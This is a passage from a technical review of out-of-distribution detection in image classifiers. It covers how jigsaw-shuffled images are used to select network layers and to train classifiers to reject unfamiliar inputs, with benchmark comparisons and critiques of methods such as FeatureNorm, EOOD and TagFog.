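FeatureNorm is weak on ResNet50. It beats plain energy there, but two refinements of energy do better. ReAct, which caps unusually large activations, averages 31.4%, and DICE, which keeps only the most important weights, averages 34.8%. On Places, ReAct accepts 33.9% of the outliers, while FeatureNorm accepts 56.8%. But the ranking of these methods depends heavily on the network. On VGG16, ReAct does worse than chance, with an AUROC of 39.0%.

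On VGG16 and MobileNetV3, selection with jigsaw images led to the last block, which a developer might well have used anyway. The large gains on those networks are therefore evidence for FeatureNorm as a score, but little evidence that jigsaws help in choosing a block. A rule without jigsaws would have made the same choice on every network except VGG11, five of the six. The rule is to use the last block, or the one before it if the last block is residual (a block that adds its output to its input). This match shows that the six choices are a weak test of the jigsaws, but not that jigsaws are useless, since such a rule is easy to find after seeing the answers.

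An experiment by Yu and colleagues gives better evidence for the choice itself. They kept other detectors' scores and replaced only the norm of the last block's features with the norm from the selected block. On ResNet18, the energy detector's average FPR95 fell from 29.7% to 17.6%, which is also lower than FeatureNorm's 25.7%. It fell from 46.5% to 35.4% on VGG11 and from 28.7% to 24.0% on WideResNet-28. For these networks, the block selected using jigsaw images was evidently a better source for the norm than the last block.

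### Does the largest ratio mark the best block?

When Yu and colleagues plotted NormRatio and detection performance for each block, the block with the largest ratio was also the best at detecting the benchmark outliers, as the method requires.

The match between the ratio and detection performance doesn't hold across networks. Of the three CIFAR-10 networks, VGG11 has the highest peak ratio (1.77) but the worst average FPR95, while WideResNet-28 has the best average FPR95 with a peak ratio of 1.36. On ResNet50, the ratio ranges only from 0.93 to 1.04 across layers, so the choice of layer depends on small differences.

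The ratio may also be unreliable for ranking blocks below first place. On WideResNet-28, the last block has the second-highest ratio, 1.28. When Yu and colleagues added its FeatureNorm to that of block 11, the average FPR95 rose from 13.5% to 19.4%, and adding a third block raised it to 31.0%. In the same set of tests on ResNet18, however, adding the second-ranked block lowered FPR95 from 27.7% to 21.1%. These results are only weak evidence about the ranking, because adding two norms isn't the same as using either alone.

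The best layer also depends on the kind of outlier. Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, computed an energy score at every layer of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 and found that different outlier sets produced their strongest responses at different layers. Later layers tended to be better for semantic shift, while early ones were good candidates for detecting corrupted images. Compared with energy at the output, an oracle choice of the best hidden layer, made using the right answers, raised AUROC from 91.8% to 98.5% on SVHN and from 89.3% to 92.1% on Places365.

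The Places365 figure suggests that a hidden layer holds evidence about those scenes that the output partly loses. The figure doesn't prove that FeatureNorm could find this evidence, because the score was different and the oracle had an extra advantage. At some of the best layers, outliers had lower energy than familiar images, the reverse of the usual pattern, and Guglielmo and Masana scored each layer using whichever direction was correct. A developer with only jigsaws has to get both the layer and the direction right. Guglielmo and Masana also tried to avoid choosing a layer by combining the energies of all layers in three ways. On near-OOD images, the best combination averaged 85.1%, below the 87.6% of ordinary energy.

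### Complexity and seams

Yu and colleagues attribute their mixed results to image complexity, roughly the amount of fine detail in an image. Shallow blocks detect edges, so a detailed image activates them strongly whatever it shows. Images of street numbers have little detail and produce a low FeatureNorm in every block except the last. Resized LSUN scenes are much more detailed. Their FeatureNorm starts higher than that of CIFAR-10 images, then falls below it in the deeper blocks, whose filters respond to larger patterns. In networks with few deep blocks, FeatureNorm has fewer layers in which to drop. On resized LSUN, FeatureNorm has an FPR95 of 8.1% with WideResNet-28 and 71.2% with the shallower VGG11.

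Places365 images are about as complex as CIFAR-10 images, so on this account only their content distinguishes them, which makes them hard to detect. The account also fits the ImageNet results, where Places is the hardest of the four outlier sets for FeatureNorm on all three networks. It doesn't explain why FeatureNorm beats energy on Places in the ImageNet tests but loses to it in the CIFAR-10 tests.

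The structure of the network may explain part of the difference. According to Yu and colleagues, the residual branch in a standard ResNet block adds only non-negative values to the block's input, so the norm tends to grow even for unfamiliar images. WideResNet arranges the same operations in a different order, and its branch can also add negative values. When Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet18 with the WideResNet order, the average FPR95 fell from 25.7% to 21.0%. On Places365, it fell from 62.5% to 49.3%, which is still higher than the 43.7% that energy achieved on the original ResNet18.

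By the same measurements, jigsaws behave like detailed images with no recognisable content. Yu and colleagues report the ratio for every block. It is 0.83 in the first block of WideResNet-28, which means that the jigsaws activate the filters more than the originals do, and it rises to 1.36 by block 11.

Seams probably cause the early excess. The first-block ratio falls as the number of seams grows, from 0.96 for 2 by 2 jigsaws to 0.83 for 3 by 3 and 0.74 for 9 by 9. For photographs turned upside down, which have no seams, it is 1.00. On ImageNet networks, where the images are larger and seams cover a smaller share of them, the ratio for 3 by 3 jigsaws is 0.98 on ResNet50 and 0.95 on VGG16. MobileNetV3 doesn't fit this pattern, with a ratio of 1.15.

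These extra edges push the choice towards deep blocks, which is sensible if the real outliers are detailed photographs. A shallow block might detect simple or blurred outliers more easily, but testing on jigsaws will never reveal that advantage.

### EOOD: the same idea with conditional entropy

EOOD, short for "entropy-based out-of-distribution detection", is a 2025 method by Yang and colleagues that keeps the 3 by 3 jigsaws and replaces both the score and the selection rule. Its score for an image is the conditional entropy between the feature maps $\mathcal{B}$ of two neighbouring blocks:

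$$f^{CE}(x,l) = H(\mathcal{B}^{(l-1)} \mid \mathcal{B}^{(l)}) = H(\mathcal{B}^{(l-1)}, \mathcal{B}^{(l)}) - H(\mathcal{B}^{(l)})$$

$H$ is entropy, the amount of information in a feature map, which EOOD estimates from distances between nearest neighbours. Subtracting the later map's entropy from the joint entropy of both maps gives the conditional entropy, which is the uncertainty about the earlier map that remains once the later one is known. If the two maps together hold 7 bits and the later one holds 5, the conditional entropy is 2 bits. Yang and colleagues interpret a low value as a sign that the block changed its input little, and expect values to differ between familiar and unfamiliar images because the network learned to process only the familiar kind.

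To choose a block, they compute the conditional entropy ratio from the difference $d_i = |f^{CE}(x_i,l) - f^{CE}(\hat{x}_i,l)|$ between each training image and its jigsaw:

$$R^{(l)} = \frac{\frac{1}{I}\sum_i d_i}{\max_i d_i}$$

They describe this ratio as the degree of separation between the two groups, but dividing the mean difference by the maximum measures how even the differences are. Suppose there are five images. At one block, every image has a difference of 0.1, so the ratio is 0.1/0.1 = 1. At another, the differences are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so the ratio is 6/10 = 0.6. The rule picks the first block, although its average difference is 60 times smaller. A single outlier can also give a good block a low ratio. If 99 images have a difference of 2 and one has a difference of 20, the ratio is 2.18/20, or about 0.11.

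Taking absolute values causes a separate problem. Suppose half the originals have an entropy of 1 and half have 2, and shuffling changes each 1 to a 2 and each 2 to a 1. Every absolute difference is 1, so the block gets a perfect ratio of 1, but the jigsaws as a group have the same entropies as the originals, so no threshold could separate them.

Entropies at different blocks may not be comparable, so some scaling is reasonable. Dividing the average signed difference by the spread of the entropies would provide that scaling and still give a higher score for greater separation.

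Still, in both networks that Yang and colleagues checked, the rule chose the block that performed best on the benchmark outliers. This was block 10 of 12 in a WideResNet-28 trained on CIFAR-10, with a ratio of 0.33, and block 12 of 16 in a WideResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with a ratio of 0.08. The chance of picking both blocks at random is 1 in 192, or 1 in 25 if the choice is limited to the last five blocks of each network. This is decent evidence that the jigsaws carried useful information, even though the formula was flawed.

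On the near-OOD sets, EOOD had a lower FPR95 than the six other post-hoc methods in the comparison. ODIN was second on every test with TinyImageNet-R, a set of resized TinyImageNet pictures. TFEM, which limits features to their typical range, was second on ImageNet-O.

| Outliers | Network | EOOD | Next best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet-R | VGG11 (CIFAR-10) | 26.6 | 54.8 |
| TinyImageNet-R | WideResNet-28 (CIFAR-10) | 26.7 | 28.6 |
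| TinyImageNet-R | VGG16 (CIFAR-100) | 39.1 | 71.1 |
| TinyImageNet-R | WideResNet-28 (CIFAR-100) | 51.9 | 67.1 |
| ImageNet-O | VGG16 (ImageNet) | 83.2 | 90.9 |
| ImageNet-O | WideResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 84.0 | 88.4 |

EOOD's gains on TinyImageNet-R are large for three of the four networks. On ImageNet-O, it does better than the other methods but still accepts more than four in five outliers. EOOD is again weak on scenes. On WideResNet-50, its FPR95 was 58.3% on SUN and 68.3% on Places, against 39.1% and 48.5% for LAPS, a refinement of TFEM. Yang and colleagues didn't use Places365 in their CIFAR tests, so it is unclear whether EOOD avoids FeatureNorm's failure there.

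They also didn't compare EOOD with FeatureNorm. The two papers share four CIFAR-10 outlier sets, which are Textures, SVHN, iSUN and resized LSUN. On WideResNet-28, the average FPR95 over these sets is 8.0% for FeatureNorm and 22.9% for EOOD. EOOD does better on VGG11, with 26.0% against FeatureNorm's 41.9%. The comparison is only rough because the training schedules for WideResNet-28 differed.

The energy baseline for VGG16 needs correcting, because the figures that Yang and colleagues give for SUN, Places and Textures are identical to those that Yu and colleagues report for MobileNetV3. With the VGG16 figures from Yu and colleagues' earlier paper, energy's average FPR95 would be 66.2% instead of 71.9%. EOOD, at 57.7%, would still be ahead of energy but behind TFEM, at 55.4%.

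### How much a block choice can reveal about jigsaws

Yang and colleagues repeated the selection on WideResNet-28 with 2 by 2, 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 jigsaws and got block 10 every time. They take this as a sign that the method is robust. The choice of block doesn't depend on how badly the object is broken up, so developers don't need to tune the grid size. NormRatio picks block 11 on the same type of network, so the "best block" depends on the score as well as the outliers.

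In their supplement, Yu and colleagues also compute NormRatio on WideResNet-28 with substitutes other than jigsaws. These are the values for four of the twelve blocks.

| Substitute | Block 1 | Block 4 | Block 11 | Block 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upside-down photographs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.19 |
| 2 by 2 jigsaws | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 3 by 3 jigsaws | 0.83 | 0.90 | 1.36 | 1.28 |
| 9 by 9 jigsaws | 0.74 | 0.77 | 1.39 | 1.34 |
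| Gaussian noise | 0.49 | 0.47 | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| Blurred photographs | 1.57 | 2.51 | 2.03 | 1.76 |

The ratio peaks at block 11 in every row except the last, and also for two other substitutes taken from earlier detection methods. Noise is a less reliable guide than the averages suggest. Its ratio at block 11 had a standard deviation of 0.22 over five runs, so a single run could easily peak at another block. The ratio for blurred photographs peaks at block 4, presumably because blurring removes the fine edges that shallow filters respond to.

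Of the comparisons, the upside-down photographs most weaken the usual explanation of why jigsaws work. An upside-down photograph of a dog still shows a whole dog, yet it selects the same block as a shuffled one, and with a higher ratio than a 2 by 2 jigsaw. Finding block 11 on this network therefore does not require destroying the object. Any alteration that keeps the fine detail but disrupts the larger arrangement might work.

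Choosing one block out of twelve is a weak test of whether jigsaws can stand in for real outliers, because quite different images can lead to the same choice. A correct choice shows that the same depth works best for jigsaws and the benchmark outliers with a given score, but not that they are equally hard to detect or that a threshold set on jigsaws would suit real outliers. A wrong choice would be more informative, since it would rule out jigsaws as a guide for that network and those outliers. So far, the published comparisons cover a handful of convolutional networks and the same few benchmarks.

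### Layer selection since 2025

Recent work has moved to CLIP and other large pretrained models, and mostly selects layers without jigsaws. The case for using a single intermediate layer looks weaker with these models. *Mysteries of the Deep* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of image model and found that switching from the last layer to one intermediate layer brought small and inconsistent gains at best. Averaging the scores from several layers helped more, especially with CLIP.

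They choose the layers from familiar images alone. For each combination they compute the scores of a set of ID images, sort them into a histogram with a share $p_b$ in each bin, and pick the combination with the lowest entropy:

$$H = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b$$

Low entropy means that the familiar images have similar scores, which should make outliers easier to distinguish. With ImageNet as the ID data and the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, the average FPR95 fell from 42.3% with the last layer to 30.7%, but on SUN it rose from 37.4% to 45.6%. The criterion is flawed because a layer that gave every image the same score, familiar or not, would have an entropy of zero and detect nothing. Jigsaws at least give the detector images to distinguish from the familiar ones.

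That gap appears in medical images. Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026), in *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*, tested two medical versions of CLIP. With one of them, early layers were best for microscope images of tissue and middle layers for brain scans, so the best depth may depend on the kind of image. On the brain scans, changing only the number of histogram bins moved AUROC by up to 19.3%. Averaging the entropy over several bin sizes made the selection more stable, but it could still choose poor layers. On near-OOD tissue images, the second model had an AUROC of 36.4% with the layers selected this way, compared with 52.7% with its last layer.

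The most informative recent experiment varies only the substitute outliers. *Not All Layers Are Equal* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe, 2026) introduces Voyager, which chooses layers separately for each image. A small router network uses CLIP's features to pick one of 1,981 combinations of layers, all of which include the last. The router learns from four training images per ImageNet class and a set of substitute outliers. The table gives the average FPR95 on four outlier sets.

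| Source of the substitutes | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Web photographs of things outside the ImageNet classes | 18.9 |
| Flowers | 23.7 |
| Food | 24.4 |
| Cars | 25.8 |
| Small crops of the training images | 26.7 |
| Synthetic features made from the training images | 27.4 |
| Birds | 28.6 |

The substitutes don't include jigsaws. The most similar are the crops, which also consist of pieces of training images. Crops did much better than the last layer alone (45.6%) and were the best substitute on textures, but on average they were 7.8 points behind the web photographs. Bird photographs did worse than crops, so real photographs weren't always better.

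The choice of substitute clearly matters in this setting, whereas most of Yu and colleagues' substitutes led to the same block. This is probably because a router has to learn far more than which of twelve blocks is best, so more of the substitute's peculiarities can affect the result. When De la Jara and colleagues used the web photographs to choose one combination for all images, FPR95 was 34.6%. An oracle given the right answer for each image reached 7.1%, so even the best substitute left much of the possible gain unrealized.

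They also trained a classifier to tell the ImageNet images from the web photographs and used its output directly as the OOD score. It accepted at least 54% of the benchmark outliers, compared with 18.9% for the router trained on the same photographs. Substitute images can thus be useful for choosing which layers to read even when they represent actual outliers poorly.

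## Training a classifier to reject shuffled images

The basic method is outlier exposure, with shuffled copies of the training images as the outliers. Unlike using jigsaws to choose a layer, training on them changes the network's weights, so anything the network learns about shuffled images, useful or not, affects how it processes every later image.

### Labels that depend on the size of the tiles

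*PuzzleShuffle* (Kanebako and Tsukamoto, 2021) starts from an experiment with perturbation-based detectors, which, like ODIN, change an image's pixels slightly before scoring it. These detectors were accurate when the domain changed but had difficulty when the image showed a new object. The finding agrees with ODIN's results on DomainNet, but it is evidence about only this family of detectors.

Their remedy was to divide training images into patches, rearrange the patches at random and train the network to treat the results as OOD data. Outlier exposure normally gives every outlier the same target, an even split between the classes. Kanebako and Tsukamoto vary the target with the size of the patches, which they call adaptive label smoothing. Ordinary label smoothing takes a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability away from the correct class $y$ and spreads it over all $K$ classes:

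$$q_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{1}[k=y] + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

With ten classes and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the target for a photograph of a dog is 82% dog and 2% for each other class. If the adaptive version sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 for large patches and 1 for tiny ones, the target for a dog jigsaw with large patches is still 82% dog, while the target for one with tiny patches is 10% for every class.

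A graded target suits coarse shuffles because people can still name most 3 by 3 jigsaws correctly. Training a network to be completely unsure about them teaches it to ignore evidence that is still there. However, a coarse jigsaw with a mildly softened label hardly works as an outlier. *PuzzleShuffle* outperformed conventional augmentation methods both at classifying familiar images and at detecting new classes. Conventional augmentation aims mainly to improve classification, so it is a fairly weak baseline for detecting new classes.

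### Shrinking the logits of jigsaw images

Yu and colleagues (2024) used a simpler scheme, with the same target for every jigsaw. They present training a model on jigsaws as new, but *PuzzleShuffle* did it three years earlier, and they do not cite it. They reason that a network that has learned how the parts of known objects fit together will be unsure about objects whose parts fit together differently. A jigsaw keeps the background of the training image but breaks up the object, so the network should be able to tell the jigsaw from the original only by the arrangement of the parts.

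The loss adds a penalty on jigsaws $\hat{x}$ to the usual cross-entropy on intact images $x$:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\left[\lVert v(\hat{x}) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $v$ is the vector of logits, and $\lambda$ is 1 in all the experiments. If the classifier outputs logits of 6, 2 and −1 for a jigsaw, the penalty is 36 + 4 + 1 = 41. Training pulls all three logits towards zero, where each class gets a probability of one third.

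This is stricter than the negative augmentation that Qin and colleagues used for transformers, which only requires even probabilities. Logits of 5, 5 and 5 would fully satisfy that loss, but here they give a penalty of 75. The network has to reduce both the differences between the logits and their overall level, which affects scores such as energy.

After training, the OOD score uses only the logits that exceed a threshold $\alpha$:

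$$S(x) = \lVert \max(v(x) - \alpha,\, 0) \rVert_2^2, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i^{(2)}$$

$v_i^{(2)}$ is the second-largest logit of training image $i$, which is normally the strongest support for a wrong class. Logits below the average of these values count as noise. Suppose $\alpha$ is 2, a familiar image has logits of 9, 3 and 0, and an unfamiliar one has 4, 3 and 1. The scores are 49 + 1 = 50 and 4 + 1 = 5, a ratio of 10. Without the threshold, the squared norms would be 90 and 26, a ratio of about 3.5. The threshold also stops large negative logits from making an image look familiar.

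### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Yu and colleagues used ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, pretrained on ImageNet. They enlarged the CIFAR images to 224 by 224 pixels and trained the model for another 15 epochs (passes through the data). The baseline is the same transformer with ordinary training, using the maximum softmax probability to detect unknown inputs. The comparison also includes VOS, which trains on artificial feature vectors, and CnC, which trains on blended and heavily corrupted images. The table shows FPR95 in per cent, averaged over five runs, for a classifier trained on each dataset.

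| Outliers | Baseline, CIFAR-10 | CnC, CIFAR-10 | Jigsaws, CIFAR-10 | Baseline, CIFAR-100 | CnC, CIFAR-100 | Jigsaws, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 26.30 | 0.30 | 2.60 | 68.05 | 2.65 | 20.95 |
| Textures | 9.54 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 55.41 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| LSUN, cropped | 25.24 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 63.09 | 16.91 | 6.66 |
| LSUN, resized | 30.27 | 6.51 | 1.29 | 61.11 | 28.04 | 8.76 |
| iSUN | 28.69 | 8.21 | 1.58 | 65.00 | 35.51 | 17.65 |
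| Places365 | 25.90 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 65.83 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Average | 24.32 | 2.67 | 0.98 | 63.08 | 13.91 | 9.10 |

VOS averaged 9.34% on CIFAR-10 and 35.48% on CIFAR-100. Jigsaw training had the best average on both, mainly because of its results on the resized LSUN and iSUN scenes, but CnC was far better on street numbers. The extra loss barely changed ordinary accuracy, which went from 97.37% to 97.45% on CIFAR-10 and from 87.35% to 87.19% on CIFAR-100.

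Most of the gain comes from the training, not the new score. With maximum softmax probability as the score, jigsaw training reduced the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 24.31% to 3.19%. Switching the score to energy lowered it to 1.40%, and switching to the logit norm lowered it to 0.98%. The choice of score still affects the ranking, because jigsaw training would have ranked behind CnC at 3.19%.

The more direct test of new content uses CIFAR-100 as the outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier. FPR95 was 36.24% for the baseline, 25.77% for VOS and 19.39% for jigsaw training. CnC did worse than the baseline, at 45.62%. Jigsaw training had only a slightly higher AUROC than VOS, at 95.70% against 94.91%.

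According to the paper's tables, jigsaw training's FPR95 is lower than the next-best method's by 63.3% on CIFAR-10, 34.6% on CIFAR-100 and 24.8% in the test of new content. The paper's text gives these reductions as 62.92%, 25.52% and 25.34%, which understates the CIFAR-100 result by about 9 percentage points.

On the six outlier sets, which differ from CIFAR-10 in both source and class, jigsaw training removed 96% of the baseline CIFAR-10 classifier's false acceptances. It removed only 46% on CIFAR-100 images, which differ in little besides class. If jigsaws were especially good stand-ins for new classes, the benefit should have been greatest on CIFAR-100, although jigsaw training still helped more there than the rival methods did.

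Yu and colleagues also used t-SNE to plot the transformer's features in two dimensions. The jigsaws fell between the familiar images and the outliers, where hard cases should lie if they are to cover easier ones. But t-SNE can distort the distances between groups, so the plot is only suggestive.

### Grid size, network type and cost

The 3 by 3 grid is a convention from earlier work, and the results don't depend very closely on it. These are the FPR95 figures for other grids, averaged over three runs.

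| Tiles per side | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 17.93 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 9.10 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 9.76 |
| 5 | 1.12 | 9.73 |
| 7 | 1.23 | 18.24 |
| 9 | 2.50 | 21.67 |

Every grid beats the baseline by a wide margin, but on CIFAR-100 only the grids with three to five tiles per side also beat CnC. Classification accuracy there fell from 87.19% to 86.45% with a 2 by 2 grid. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to jigsaws that stay too close to the original and sometimes fail to divide the object. The loss then penalises the network for recognising an object it should recognise. The graded labels in *PuzzleShuffle* address this problem.

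The improvement was smaller for a convolutional network. The FPR95 of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 fell by 62%, from 38.35% to 14.47%, compared with 86% for the transformer. On the same network, CnC had a worse FPR95 (20.66%) but a better AUROC (95.85% against 92.94%). Yu and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks are less able to relate distant patches of an image. This would fit their account of why jigsaws work, but results from one convolutional network aren't enough to establish it.

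Training takes about twice as long because each batch contains the jigsaws as well as the originals. On one graphics card, an epoch of 50,000 CIFAR-100 images took 57.4 seconds instead of 28.9, and memory use rose by about 70%, from 6,710 to 11,366 megabytes. An epoch with CnC took 260.4 seconds. Over 15 epochs, jigsaw training adds only about seven minutes, but doubling the training time would matter for a model that takes weeks to train.

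### Learning the seams instead of the layout

A network can reduce the penalty on jigsaws by using any feature that separates them from photographs, not just the arrangement of parts. It could easily use the seams. A 3 by 3 jigsaw almost always has seams at one third and two thirds of its height and width, where an intact photograph rarely has straight breaks. A network could satisfy the loss by lowering its logits whenever it detected these breaks, without learning how the parts of a dog fit together.

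Yu and colleagues suggest that, with too many tiles, the model may rely only on the edges between them, and they recommend three to five tiles a side. But coarse grids also have these edges, so using fewer tiles makes the model less likely to use this shortcut but doesn't rule it out.

*Puzzle-AE*, an earlier method for spotting unfamiliar images (2020), cuts each picture into four pieces, rearranges them and trains a network to reconstruct the original. An image that the network reconstructs badly counts as novel. *Puzzle-AE* adds adversarial noise to the puzzles to make edges and other low-level statistics less useful. It also blacks out one piece at random or turns it grey. The jigsaw classifier has no comparable protection against low-level cues.

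Networks trained on scrambled images can learn shortcuts. *Beyond Classification* (2026) describes puzzle solvers trained on images scrambled block by block with a secret key to protect privacy. Some solvers did well when training and test images shared a key but dropped towards chance when the key changed, because they had learned traces of the scrambling procedure. A jigsaw has no fixed key, since the order of the tiles is random each time, but on a fixed grid the cuts always fall in the same places, so a classifier could still learn to detect them.

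The CIFAR results suggest that edges may matter. The jigsaw-trained classifiers reject only two sets almost perfectly, Places365 and Textures. On CIFAR-100, acceptance of Places365 scenes fell from 65.83% to 0.03%, although the group's layer-selection experiments on CIFAR-10 had performed poorly on the same collection.

Image size may be the reason. CIFAR photographs measure 32 by 32 pixels and look blurry when enlarged to 224 by 224. Places365 and Textures contain much larger photographs. If these were not first reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, they were far sharper than any enlarged CIFAR photograph. Jigsaws cut after enlargement would be the only training images with abrupt edges, so a network that learned to reject images with abrupt edges would reject both sets regardless of what they showed.

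The rival methods' results fit this explanation. CnC also trains on artificially altered images, and it accepted at most 0.28% of either set. VOS never shows the network an altered image, and its CIFAR-100 classifier accepted 17.46% of Textures and 40.93% of Places365. The explanation is an inference from these results, and could be tested by shrinking the images in both sets to 32 pixels first. Leaving out both sets doesn't change the ranking. Over the other four, jigsaw training averages 1.5% on CIFAR-10 and 13.5% on CIFAR-100, against 4.0% and 20.8% for CnC.

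The grid results are a second, weaker hint. With two or seven tiles a side, every cut falls between two of the transformer's patches, so no patch contains a seam. On CIFAR-100, these two grids had about twice the FPR95 of the grids with three to five tiles a side, whose cuts run through patches. The 9 by 9 grid does not fit this pattern, since its cuts also run through patches but it did worst of all.

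However, seams can't explain all of the improvement. CIFAR-100 photographs have no seams and are the same size as CIFAR-10 photographs, yet jigsaw training nearly halved the number of them that a CIFAR-10 classifier accepted. Part of that reduction may come from the change of score, since the baseline used the maximum softmax probability, but on the other outliers the training had a large effect even when the score stayed the same.

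A control experiment could test whether the trained network relies on the seams between tiles or on their layout. The experimenter would cut a photograph of a dog along the grid, trim a few pixels from each tile, enlarge the tiles slightly to fill the gaps and put them back in their original places. The resulting picture has seams but still shows a whole dog. If the network gives this picture low logits, it has learned to detect seams. If it accepts this picture but rejects the shuffled one, it is using the layout.

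### What pretraining had already taught the network

Before training on CIFAR images, the transformer had learned to classify ImageNet photographs, including tigers, lions, mushrooms and streetcars, which are also classes in CIFAR-100. When the CIFAR-10 classifier rejects a tiger, it is therefore rejecting an animal that the same network had once learned to label. *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) calls such inputs PT-OOD, short for "pre-trained OOD". Earlier research had assumed that outliers were completely new to the network.

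All the methods in the comparison started from the same pretrained network, so pretraining alone doesn't explain why jigsaws performed best. Jigsaws may still need it to work well. A network that already has features for tigers needs only a little more training to stop classifying them as cats, but one that has never seen a tiger can't learn those features from shuffled cats, frogs and lorries. Overlap between the pretraining data and the unknown classes could also do harm, if strong features for tigers produce large logits for whichever known class most resembles a tiger.

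The test with CIFAR-100 outliers is therefore the best evidence that the classifier doesn't rely on the seam shortcut, but it is also the result that pretraining is most likely to have affected.

Another experiment by Yu and colleagues avoids most of this problem. It uses ImageNet for both pretraining and the ID data, so pretraining gives the network no extra information about the outliers. A slightly larger transformer had an average FPR95 of 49.91% after jigsaw training, compared with 68.59% for the baseline, 51.03% for VOS and 73.40% for CnC. Jigsaws clearly help here, but their lead over VOS shrinks to 1.1 points, a relative difference of 2%.

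The familiar photographs in the ImageNet test are large too, so the test also removes the difference in sharpness. Either change might explain the smaller lead, and so might the harder task of handling 1,000 classes. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the outliers were images of clothing and Japanese characters. Jigsaw training again did best, accepting 1.90% of them against 2.42% for VOS, but even the baseline accepted only 3.54%.

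### Text descriptions alongside the jigsaws

TagFog, a method by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), changes both the label of the jigsaws and what the network learns about the known classes. It treats jigsaws as an extra class, so a classifier for 100 classes has 101 outputs. This applies the learning-theory idea of grouping everything unknown under one additional label.

A penalty on the norm makes the network reduce its support for all the known classes, whereas an extra class lets it keep some of that support as long as the evidence for "jigsaw" outweighs it. If the logits for dog and jigsaw are 5 and 9, the jigsaw class gets 98% of the probability between the two. But a real outlier without seams or misplaced parts might produce logits of 5 and 0, and the classifier would confidently call it a dog. The extra class is safe only if real outliers activate the same features as jigsaws, or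 if the training also improves the other features.

TagFog's second component works on those other features. Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT describe each known class, turned the descriptions into vectors and used these as anchors for training the image encoder, the part of the network that produces features. A description of a tiger might mention stripes, whiskers and a long tail. A network trained on labels alone can leave out any of these if another cue is enough to identify tigers among the known classes. Training with an anchor based on the whole description encourages the network to keep them, and such features could later reveal that a new animal matches only part of the description.

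In their ablation, they switched the jigsaws and text anchors on and off to measure what each contributed. Jigsaws accounted for more of the improvement on CIFAR-100, while text anchors accounted for more on ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet. Both datasets have 100 classes, so the number of classes can't explain the difference, but image size or the choice of outliers could. In small images, seams take up more of the picture and each tile holds less recognisable detail.

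Yu and colleagues found the same pattern, with jigsaws holding a large lead on CIFAR and a very small one on ImageNet. Two groups using different losses thus found that jigsaws helped most with small images. Jigsaws will probably help less with ordinary photographs than the CIFAR figures suggest.

### A 2026 method with shuffled tiles and colours

Jigsaw outliers are still used in *Sharpness-aware Fine-Tuning for OOD Detection* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which adjusts a trained classifier in only 50 training steps. The method shuffles the patches of each training image and also its red, green and blue channels. The patch size is chosen at random at every step from seven values between 2 and 60, which makes it harder for the network to rely on cuts in fixed positions. Because the channels are shuffled, these outliers, unlike ordinary jigsaws, don't keep the colours of the training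 data.

The loss is that of standard outlier exposure. What is new is the optimizer, sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights $w$ where the loss $L$ stays low even after the worst small change $\epsilon$:

$$\min_w \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le \rho} L(w+\epsilon)$$

Suppose one setting of the weights has a loss of 0.10, which rises to 0.90 when the weights change slightly, while another has a loss of 0.15, which rises only to 0.20. Ordinary training leads to the first setting, and sharpness-aware training leads to the second. Zhang and colleagues expect the flatter solution to work better when real outliers differ from the training outliers, as they do when a developer has only jigsaw images as training outliers. They apply the changes only to the network's normalization layers, which rescale its internal signals, because changing every weight could interfere with detection.

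The table shows FPR95 in per cent for a ResNetv2-101 trained on ImageNet, before and after these 50 steps. The average covers iNaturalist (nature photographs), SUN, Places and Textures.

| Score | Average, before | Average, after | Textures, before | Textures, after | Places, before | Places, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.96 | 53.96 | 82.73 | 38.72 | 81.44 | 73.20 |
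| Energy | 71.03 | 45.52 | 80.87 | 30.80 | 73.02 | 63.70 |
| RankFeat | 36.80 | 32.50 | 37.29 | 27.29 | 39.34 | 37.88 |
| ASH | 31.44 | 27.98 | 14.73 | 8.53 | 51.37 | 51.81 |
| VRA | 30.85 | 27.41 | 23.88 | 11.79 | 45.83 | 47.12 |
| SCALE | 28.93 | 25.79 | 15.78 | 8.63 | 47.29 | 48.33 |

The network had been trained only on ImageNet, which also supplies the familiar images, so these gains don't depend on earlier training on other data. Enlargement also doesn't make the outliers look unusually sharp. Shuffled images can therefore improve a detector without the two confounds in the CIFAR experiments.

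The improvement is very uneven, though. With the energy score, FPR95 falls by 50 points on Textures but by only 9 on Places. With the three best scores, ASH, VRA and SCALE, it falls on Textures and rises slightly on Places. The training seems to help most with outliers that resemble the shuffled images. A close-up of bark or fabric is similar to a finely shuffled photograph because it has plenty of local detail but no object with a particular layout, whereas a kitchen or a street has whole objects in a natural arrangement. Scenes remain difficult, as they were for the layer-selection methods.

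The method also worked on a transformer, T2T-ViT-24, where it lowered FPR95 by an average of 9.1 points across three scores. It did not help a ResNet50 with batch normalization, one of the most widely used convolutional designs.

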